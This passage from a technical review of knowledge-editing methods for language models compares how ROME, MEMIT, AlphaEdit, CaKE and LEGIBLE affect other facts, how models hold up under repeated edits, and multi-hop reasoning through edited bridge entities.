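Strong shifts also weaken whatever else the residual stream contains. Each layer normalises the incoming vector to a standard size, so if one part grows, the others shrink. Suppose an edit vector a is orthogonal to a vector b of equal length, which carries the rest of the information. Normalising a + b gives a component along b of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Normalising 6a + b reduces it to 1/√37, or about 0.16. This could explain why fluency collapses along with specificity, because the model needs more than the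 edited object to write a normal sentence.

A single edit may already be stronger than it needs to be. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that unedited Llama 3 8B gives the facts it knows an average probability of 49 percent. After edits with EMMET, a version of ROME for batches, the new facts averaged 99 percent. Stopping the search as soon as the new object was the top prediction in every training context lowered this to 61 percent and cut editing time to about a quarter. Redundant Editing could use the same stopping rule for each copy, or stop adding copies once the new answer is secure.

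He and colleagues also think ROME overrides the old fact without erasing it. In 46 percent of cases, the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens after an edit. This fits their explanation, but as with KELE's retain score, a famous city could rank highly even if the edit had erased the fact.

### Facts that one rank-one update damages

A single ROME edit does the most damage to other facts about the edited subject, but CounterFact's specificity test doesn't measure this damage because it covers only other subjects. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, GPT-J ranked the right answer above the edited object for 80.4 percent of other facts about the edited subject before a ROME edit, and for 6.8 percent after. For facts about other subjects with the same relation, the figure fell only from 84.3 to 79.6 percent.

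Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied this imbalance in small models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations, linked them in artificial knowledge graphs, and trained GPT-2-style models of 6, 12 and 24 layers until the models reproduced about 99 percent of the facts. They then changed individual facts with ROME. Depending on their size, the models retained 17 to 57 percent of the other facts about the edited subject, but at least 99 percent of the facts that shared only the relation.

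Most of this happens because the keys don't specify the relation. Takahashi and colleagues measured how strongly each update acted on the keys of other facts. In a 6-layer model, the average was 19.2 for facts with the same subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation. The gap was smaller in the deeper models, at 5.9 and 4.7 in one 24-layer model.

Subjects with many links, which would include a country such as Spain, can be riskier to edit. In graphs where a few entities have many links and most have few, as in real knowledge graphs, the number of links a subject had correlated strongly with the total damage from editing it, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.94. In graphs with evenly spread links, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33.

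In two of the three models trained on the more realistic graph, edits that changed the subject's representation more also tended to do more damage, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.71. The third, with 24 layers, showed no such relationship. Redundant Editing makes this change to the representation larger. The result may not transfer directly, since the small models used one-token names and all the edits were in the first layer. In GPT-J, six copies also overwrote facts about unrelated subjects on a large scale, which single edits to the small models didn't do.

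Among facts about the same subject, those with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to change. If the same pattern holds in full-sized models, editing the fact about Spain's capital should be more likely to change the model's answer about its largest city than about its currency. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, found that edits also distort the representations of entities they don't target, which harms both recall and reasoning. They saw signs of the same effect in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

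### Damage from repeated edits

Writing one fact separately into six layers resembles writing many facts one after another into the same layers, because in both cases no update accounts for what the others have already added. Over many edits, this can ruin a model. Meng and colleagues report that GPT-J answered 27.0 percent of unrelated questions correctly before editing, but only 0.9 percent after 10,000 successive ROME edits based on zsRE. When MEMIT wrote the same facts as a single batch, the score was 26.6 percent.

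Gupta and colleagues traced much of the damage to growth in the edited matrices. They wrote 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, using MEMIT on layers 4 to 8. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their size, grew to more than ten times its original value. The MLP output of layer 8 rose from about 1 percent to almost 40 percent of the combined length of all the vectors that the model's components add to the residual stream. After editing, the five edited layers together accounted for 85 percent.

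ENCORE combines the early stopping rule with a penalty on the size of the change to each matrix. After 10,000 edits, its efficacy was 88.8 percent, compared with 49.7 percent for ordinary MEMIT. Specificity was 60.1 percent compared with 51.3 percent, and fluency was 524 compared with 373. Even MEMIT's 373 is higher than the 290 that GPT-J scored with six copies of a single fact, although the models differ.

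In November 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), compared three ways of handling repeated edits. The simplest computes each update without regard to earlier edits, and it typically failed after a few hundred. AlphaEdit and similar methods add the keys of earlier edits to those they protect, which kept models stable for thousands of edits. The third method produces the same matrix that a single batch would have produced. With old and new facts weighted equally, its update is

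W(j+1) = W(j) + (v − W(j)k) kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the new fact's key and value, both taken from the original model. A is the sum of the old keys' matrix K₀K₀ᵀ and a term kkᵀ for every edit so far, including the new one. The part in parentheses is the difference between the value the matrix should return and the one it already returns. If earlier edits have supplied part of the value, the new edit adds only the rest.

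Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on weight growth under each approach. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for independent edits, rises with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect earlier keys, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent method. These limits assume that keys and shifts remain bounded, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse.

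Applied to MEMIT, the third method still had a 91.3 percent success rate after 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B based on CounterFact. Liu and colleagues describe its performance as high on all three editing measures, but only 11.3 percent of unrelated facts kept their original answers after the first 1,000 edits, and 8.8 percent after 10,000. A model can lose many individual facts and still keep its general abilities, since the MMLU score fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 percent between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

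Other groups stabilise repeated edits differently. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Their method, REVIVE, protects the directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines a normalisation step that several successful methods share. This step limits the size of the updates and makes them nearly perpendicular to one another, so new edits interfere less with old ones.

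Liu and colleagues prove their exact equivalence for a single layer, or for several layers with independent objectives. Redundant Editing fits the second case, so their formula could help each of its layers hold many facts, but it would not stop the six layers from each adding a full-strength shift for the same fact. To prevent that, each layer's edit would have to account for what the layers below it had already added.

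## Tests of what the next reasoning step reads, 2025 to 2026

IFMET, ACE and Redundant Editing are all based on the assumption that multi-hop reasoning fails because some of the layers it uses lack the new object, so they write the object into more layers. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers examined what the next reasoning step reads from the model's internal state, and whether an edit changes it. Their results suggest that writing the object into deeper layers works better for some multi-hop questions than for others.

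### CaKE and MCircKE

Yao and colleagues, who designed CaKE, argue that an edit confined to a few layers works only if the model represents the right entity when it reaches those layers. They compared ROME, which edits an early layer, with WISE, which keeps an edited copy of a late MLP layer and switches to it when a question seems to concern an edited fact. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 16.7 percent when the edited fact was the first hop and 7.8 percent when it was the second, while WISE scored 49.9 and 67.4 percent. The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5 7B, though ROME's two scores differed by only about 2 points. As in He and colleagues' single-layer tests, an early edit comes too soon for a later hop, while a late edit misses a first hop that the model has already completed with the old fact. CaKE therefore trains every layer with LoRA, using written examples about coloured clothes and book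 pages in which the new fact is sometimes the first step and sometimes the last. These examples roughly doubled Llama 3's score on the original MQuAKE sample, from 27.6 percent after LoRA training on the plain facts to 57.3 percent after CaKE.

MCircKE, the method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, also uses LoRA but trains only the components in a traced circuit. To find the circuit, it compares a multi-hop prompt with a copy that names someone else, such as Lionel Messi instead of the football coach Fernando Santos. It scores each connection between components by how much the signal differs between the two prompts and how strongly the output responds to that signal. In GPT-J it keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring connections. After editing, GPT-J answered 59.3 percent of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 56.3 percent after CaKE and 23.2 percent after ROME. In the locality tests,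 scores on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, shifted by only 0.10 and 0.24 points. The tracing prompt chains together the original facts from the test case, so the method uses information about the coming question that a user wouldn't normally supply. The baseline scores also differ widely between papers. On Qwen2.5 7B and the corrected MQuAKE sample, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* reports 39.0 percent for ROME and 35.4 for CaKE, whereas Yao and colleagues reported 8.8 and 63.1.

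### Questions that end in the new object and questions that pass through it

Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) separates two kinds of question that most multi-hop scores combine. After the edit from Madrid to Hartford, the answer to the Barcelona question is "Hartford", the word the edit taught the model to produce. To complete "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the model must instead use Hartford as a bridge entity and combine it with a fact about Hartford that it already knew.

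For a two-hop chain with one edit, this is the familiar division between later-hop and first-hop edits. If both facts change, the answer is again a newly written object.

Fine-tuning and locate-then-edit have opposite weaknesses. Shi tested plain fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The fine-tuned models answered 81 to 89 percent of the questions that end in the new object, but only 30 percent of those that pass through it. PMET, a locate-then-edit method, had done better on the second kind of question than on the first when tested on GPT-J.

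A combined score can hide fine-tuning's weakness. In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the final answer is an object written by an edit. CaKE scored 75 percent on the whole set. On a separate set of 213 questions in which the new object is an intermediate step, it scored 27 percent, no better than plain fine-tuning. CaKE's reasoning examples therefore seem to help mainly when the answer is the word it was trained to write.

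Many of the errors resemble the blocked answers that ROME and MEMIT produce. Models trained with plain fine-tuning or CaKE named the new object instead of going on to the next fact in 25 to 56 percent of the questions they got wrong. For example, after an edit that made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country.

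### Inserting the right entity

Shi first looked for the layers in which unedited models use a bridge entity. For the mayor question, the procedure would start with the phrase "the capital city of Spain", whose last token is "Spain". In one layer, it would replace the vector at that token with the one the same layer produces at "Madrid" in the neutral sentence "This is about Madrid". The remaining layers would then run as usual.

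The best insertions raised accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent. They worked at layers 2–10 in Qwen2.5, 0–10 in Llama 3 and 6–12 in Qwen3, and were less effective at later layers. The scores are low partly because Shi didn't first check that the models knew the second fact. Even writing the entity's name in the prompt gave only 22–34 percent accuracy. Inserting a vector at early enough layers was 60–90 percent as effective as writing the name.

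Two other experiments support this order of events. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model with the logit lens and found that the bridge entity already had a high probability by layer 5, at the token for the first relation. The final answer became more probable only after that layer, at the token for the second relation. Yao and colleagues replaced the bridge entity at the prompt's last token, such as China for France in a question about currency. The answer changed to match the new entity in 85 percent of cases on Llama 3 and 97 percent on Qwen2.5.

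Shi then checked whether fine-tuning makes the bridge resemble the new entity. Shi measured the squared distance between the bridge's vector in the test question and the new entity's vector in the neutral sentence, divided by the squared length of the new entity's vector. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. After fine-tuning, the models could state the new fact, but the bridge's vector was slightly farther from the new entity's vector than before.

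The comparison between old and new entities gives a similar result. At the same layer, the bridge was closer to the new entity in 38 percent of questions after fine-tuning and 37 percent after CaKE. It was already closer in 23 percent before the edit, when the model would not be expected to represent the new entity, so the measure is fairly noisy for individual questions.

In the most direct test, Shi repaired the bridge in already edited models by inserting the unedited model's vector for the new entity there, without changing the weights. On Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent for every fine-tuning method tested. The repaired models reached 35–45 percent on Llama 3 and 45–51 percent on Qwen3. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent.

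These controls matter because a vector from a clean sentence might help regardless of which entity it represents. Zhang and colleagues lacked such a control when they removed the bridge entity from GPT-J. The old entity is usually the same type as the new one (both may be countries, for example), so Shi's result depends on the specific entity the bridge represents.

A wrong bridge seems to account for most of the failure after fine-tuning, but Shi's conclusion that only the bridge is wrong and the second hop remains intact is a little too strong. In unedited models, the same insertion gave 68 percent on Qwen2.5, 57 on Llama 3 and 58 on Qwen3, all higher than in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning apparently also does some damage to the next lookup or to how the model reads the bridge.

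### LEGIBLE

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds the missing target to fine-tuning. It is not a locate-then-edit method, because it has no closed-form weight update. Gradient descent adjusts small LoRA matrices in every layer, using the loss

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to complete the edited sentence and six paraphrases of it correctly. The second is the distance described above, applied to a few phrases that refer to the bridge:

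L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t(o\*)‖² / ‖e_t(o\*)‖²

For the Spanish edit, d would be a phrase such as "the capital city of Spain" or "Spain's capital city", and h_t(d) is the vector at its last token after layer t. The target e_t(o\*) is the unedited model's vector for "Hartford" in "This is about Hartford", at the same layer. If the target were (3, 4) and the phrase produced (3, 2), the difference would be (0, 2) and the loss 4/25, or 0.16. LEGIBLE averages this loss over four phrases, written with help from the model being edited, which generates a name for the answer's role, such as "capital".

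The third term keeps the edit from spreading to other countries:

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h_t(d′) − h_t⁰(d′)‖² / ‖h_t⁰(d′)‖²

Here s′ is another subject with the same relation, such as France, d′ is the matching phrase about s′, and h_t⁰ is the unedited model's vector. LEGIBLE uses three such subjects per edit and sets w to 3. It needs no multi-hop examples. Each edit takes about 11 seconds when eight train together on one large graphics card.

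Layer t comes from the attention-blocking rule mentioned with ACE. The model must keep at least 90 percent of its correct answers when attention to the bridge is blocked from layer t. Qwen2.5 kept 86 percent with blocking from layer 22 and 99 percent from layer 24, so its t is 24. The rule gives layer 18 for Llama 3 and layer 26 for Qwen3.

Even blocking attention from the early layers removed only 40 to 48 percent of the correct answers. In the remaining cases, the model must have reached the answer another way, such as through a memorised shortcut or information held at other tokens. The rule therefore describes where the model stops depending on that one position, not every way it answers two-hop questions.

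Insertions work best in earlier layers, but the training target can be set where reading ends because training can also alter the layers below it, while an insertion changes only one layer. When Shi set the target at layer 10 of Qwen2.5, the bridge drifted away from the new entity again, reaching a distance of 0.56 by layer 24. With the target at layer 24, the distance there was 0.16, and the bridge began moving toward the new entity from layer 8.

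### Accuracy with LEGIBLE

The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three result columns cover the 213 questions that pass through the new object, and the last three cover the mixed two-hop cases.

| Method | Qwen2.5, through | Llama 3, through | Qwen3, through | Qwen2.5, mixed | Llama 3, mixed | Qwen3, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | 54 | 51 | 52 | – | – | – |
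| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 75 | 75 | 73 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 83 | 83 | 79 |

In these scores, an answer is correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, in either of two wordings. If outputs that also name the bridge entity or the old answer count as wrong, LEGIBLE's scores fall to between 45 and 53 percent and plain fine-tuning's to between 11 and 21 percent, so LEGIBLE's lead doesn't depend on lenient scoring.

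Shi stresses that models use facts written by LEGIBLE more often than facts they learned in training. The table alone can't establish this, because the new chains lead to different answers, which may be easier to recall. To remove that difficulty, Shi used LEGIBLE to write facts that Qwen2.5 already knew back into the model unchanged. Shi then tested the model on two-hop questions whose second relation was absent from training. Accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent. When Shi wrote all 213 facts into one set of LoRA matrices, LEGIBLE reached 81 percent, so the benefit shrinks when many facts share the same weights.

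Another experiment kept the loss, layer and phrases the same but changed the target vector. Output embeddings, which favour the new object as the next word, gave 22 to 23 percent across the three models. Input embeddings gave 25 to 27 percent, and another entity's vector gave 15 to 23 percent. A vector taken when the model had already read the new object's name and was about to copy it worked much better, at 49 to 67 percent. The bridge evidently has to encode more than a tendency to produce the right word.

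LEGIBLE's training phrases could have given it an advantage by matching the test questions. About a quarter of the 213 questions contain one of these phrases word for word, but LEGIBLE scored 62 to 69 percent on the others, almost the same as on the full set. The answer appears in the training text for 31 questions. Without those questions, LEGIBLE still scored 57 to 66 percent, compared with 20 to 22 percent for fine-tuning.

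LEGIBLE also outscored CaKE on the part of RippleEdits where the edited fact comes first, with 49 to 63 percent against 29 to 31 percent. In a separate benchmark, Shi taught models sets of 20 facts linking fictional people to real things, such as the bridge where someone works. LEGIBLE answered 41 percent of two-hop questions correctly with Qwen2.5 and 49 percent with Llama 3, compared with 11 and 17 percent for fine-tuning. When the question named the real entity directly, accuracy was 66 and 67 percent, well above LEGIBLE's two-hop scores.

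### AlphaEdit's null-space constraint

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the only locate-then-edit method in Shi's experiments, is a variant of MEMIT with stronger protection for old facts. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, whereas AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions in which old keys have almost no component.

The method starts with the matrix K₀, whose columns are 100,000 sampled keys, and finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero marks a direction in which the sampled keys have almost no component. AlphaEdit collects those with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 as the columns of a matrix Û, and defines

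P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its component in these unused directions. An update of the form ΔP therefore has practically no effect on the sampled keys:

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The unused directions make up the null space of K₀, hence the name of the constraint. Within them, AlphaEdit looks for the update that best produces the new values while staying small and leaving earlier edits alone. The solution is

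ΔP = R K₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new facts' keys, R the differences between their desired and current values, and K_p the keys of earlier edits. The matrix P depends only on the sampled keys, so AlphaEdit can compute it once and use it for every edit.

For a single edit with key k and no earlier edits, another key k′ receives this share of the shift:

kᵀPk′ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Suppose all the sampled keys point along (0, 1), so P keeps only the first coordinate. An edited fact with key (6, 8) receives 36/37 of the shift, or 97 percent. The key (0, 10) receives none, even though it overlaps heavily with the edited key. But a key that the sample missed, such as (8, 6), receives 48/37, or 130 percent. The guarantee covers the directions in the sample and can leave other facts more exposed to the edit.

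AlphaEdit's protection is partial. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, Fang and colleagues measured a specificity of 75.5 percent with AlphaEdit and 63.6 percent with MEMIT, compared with 83.1 percent before editing. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained 75.7 percent for AlphaEdit in the same setting, but found that performance deteriorated after about 5,000 edits and that AlphaEdit's advantage was less consistent in newer model families.

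### AlphaEdit and LEGIBLE by position of the edit

Shi applied AlphaEdit to one case at a time and restored the weights after each one, so damage from repeated editing can't explain the results. The table shows the percentage of mixed two-hop cases answered correctly, grouped by which fact changed.

| Edited fact | Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE | Llama 3, AlphaEdit | Llama 3, LEGIBLE | Qwen3, AlphaEdit | Qwen3, LEGIBLE |
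|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 58 | 80 | 30 | 61 | 39 | 70 |
| Second only | 9 | 82 | 6 | 94 | 12 | 73 |
| Both | 10 | 85 | 2 | 86 | 2 | 89 |

AlphaEdit does far better with first-hop edits than with later-hop ones, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues found with PMET. The Llama 3 scores in the first row come from only 23 questions, so 30 and 61 percent correspond to about 7 and 14 questions. On the larger set of 213 questions that pass through the new object, AlphaEdit scored 46 to 53 percent, well above both fine-tuning and CaKE.

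The position of the edit helps explain this. In "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the phrase that refers to the bridge ends at "Spain", which is also the subject's last token, where locate-then-edit methods apply their edits. AlphaEdit adds its new value there in early layers, before the next hop has finished using that position. In Qwen2.5, the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68 percent of layers 2 to 24 after AlphaEdit, compared with 84 percent after LEGIBLE.

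Across 18 edited versions of Qwen2.5, this share correlated with accuracy at 0.95. The 18 versions are not all independent tests, because several are variants of LEGIBLE with different weights or targets. The pattern also holds within fine-tuning, CaKE and a third method, none of which trains the bridge to match the entity. Models edited with these three methods answered 36 to 45 percent of questions correctly when the bridge was closer to the new entity in most of these layers, and 14 to 24 percent otherwise.

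The questions in the second row end in the new object, and plain fine-tuning already answers most such questions correctly. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of LEGIBLE's high scores on these later-hop edits, and LEGIBLE's extra terms mainly repair first-hop edits.

That success comes with more spillover onto facts that were not edited. The next table shows the percentage of known facts that stayed intact after an edit to a fact with the same relation but a different subject.

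| Method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 42 | 26 | 33 |
| CaKE | 39 | 25 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 66 | 46 | 62 |
| AlphaEdit | 98 | 99 | 93 |

LEGIBLE does better than the other fine-tuning methods but still loses between a third and just over half of these facts. This damage does not show up on general benchmarks. Yao and colleagues found that CaKE changed Llama 3's scores on four such benchmarks, including MMLU, by less than one point, but in Shi's test the model lost three quarters of the neighbouring facts after CaKE edits.

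Spillover could therefore explain some of the success of LEGIBLE, IFMET and Redundant Editing in the second row of the earlier table. AlphaEdit causes almost no spillover, and models edited with it answer almost none of these questions. Spillover is less of a concern for questions that pass through the new object, because repeating "Hartford" doesn't produce the mayor's name.

LEGIBLE can reduce the damage by protecting more subjects. In a development set of 100 cases, protecting 30 subjects instead of 3 increased the share of surviving neighbours from 64 to 80 percent. Accuracy on questions that pass through the new object stayed about the same, at 56 and 59 percent, but overall two-hop accuracy fell from 77 to 71 percent. That fall is consistent with spillover having supplied some of the correct answers, though it amounts to only about six cases.

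### Do IFMET and ACE change the bridge?

Shi argues that IFMET and ACE change where a model writes the answer but not what the bridge becomes. This is a prediction based on the design of the two methods, as Shi ran neither.

The prediction is reasonable for the Barcelona question, but it isn't a criticism. The bridge in that question is Spain, which the edit should leave unchanged. The lookup that follows has to change, which is the purpose of IFMET's second edit. LEGIBLE targets the new object as a bridge, and that target has no direct role in such a question.

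The mayor question is a better test, and here the claim is probably too strong for IFMET. IFMET's first stage is an ordinary PMET edit at the subject's last token in early layers. AlphaEdit writes in the same place and, according to Shi's own measurements, moves the bridge toward the new entity. PMET computes its update differently, but its success with first-hop edits suggests a similar effect.

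IFMET's second stage could help or hurt. Yao and colleagues' version for Qwen2.5 edits layers 15 to 18, before the model finishes using the bridge at layer 24. The altered weights act at every token, not only at the end of the prompt, so they could also change the vector for "the capital city of Spain". This might bring that vector closer to the model's normal representation of Hartford. But the search behind the second edit rewards only producing the word "Hartford", and Shi's experiment with output embeddings suggests that this isn't enough.

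The claim is more plausible for ACE on Qwen3, where it edits layers 25 and above. The model has nearly finished using the bridge by layer 26, so an edit there can do little to change what the next hop reads. Whether the claim holds for GPT-J depends on which published layer numbers are right, because one set includes an ordinary early edit at layers 3 to 8.

Existing results can't settle what the next reasoning step reads. Zhang and colleagues studied the bridge entity in unedited GPT-J, then judged IFMET mainly by its answers. Yang and colleagues likewise report accuracy, efficacy and specificity for ACE, with only one worked example of the computation after an edit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* tracked the new bridge entity in models edited with MCircKE. The entity's median rank among possible next words at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. This shows that the model was closer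 to outputting the entity's name, but the next hop may need a representation that the logit lens doesn't measure.

A direct test could use Shi's 213 questions and the existing version of IFMET for Qwen2.5. Researchers would edit each case four ways: with PMET alone (IFMET's first stage), with IFMET's second stage alone, with both stages, and with ACE. Before and after editing, they would record the vector after each layer from 2 to 24, at the last token of the phrase that refers to the bridge, and measure its distances to the old and new entities. If Shi is right, IFMET and ACE should leave these distances almost unchanged. If PMET alone moves the vector toward the new entity, Shi's claim is wrong for IFMET's first stage, and comparing PMET with full IFMET would show what the second stage adds.

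The researchers should then insert the unedited model's vector for the new entity into each edited model, as Shi did after fine-tuning. A large rise in accuracy would mean that the edit had left the bridge entity's vector wrong. If the model still failed almost as often, the cause would be the next lookup or a competing answer such as "Hartford".

Later-hop edits need a separate version of the test. After IFMET has changed Spain's capital to "Hartford", researchers could take the Barcelona question and replace the vector for Spain with the one for France. If the model looks up the capital of whichever country the vector represents, its answer should switch to "Paris". If it still answered "Hartford", the deeper edit would be responding to the form of the question rather than to Spain.
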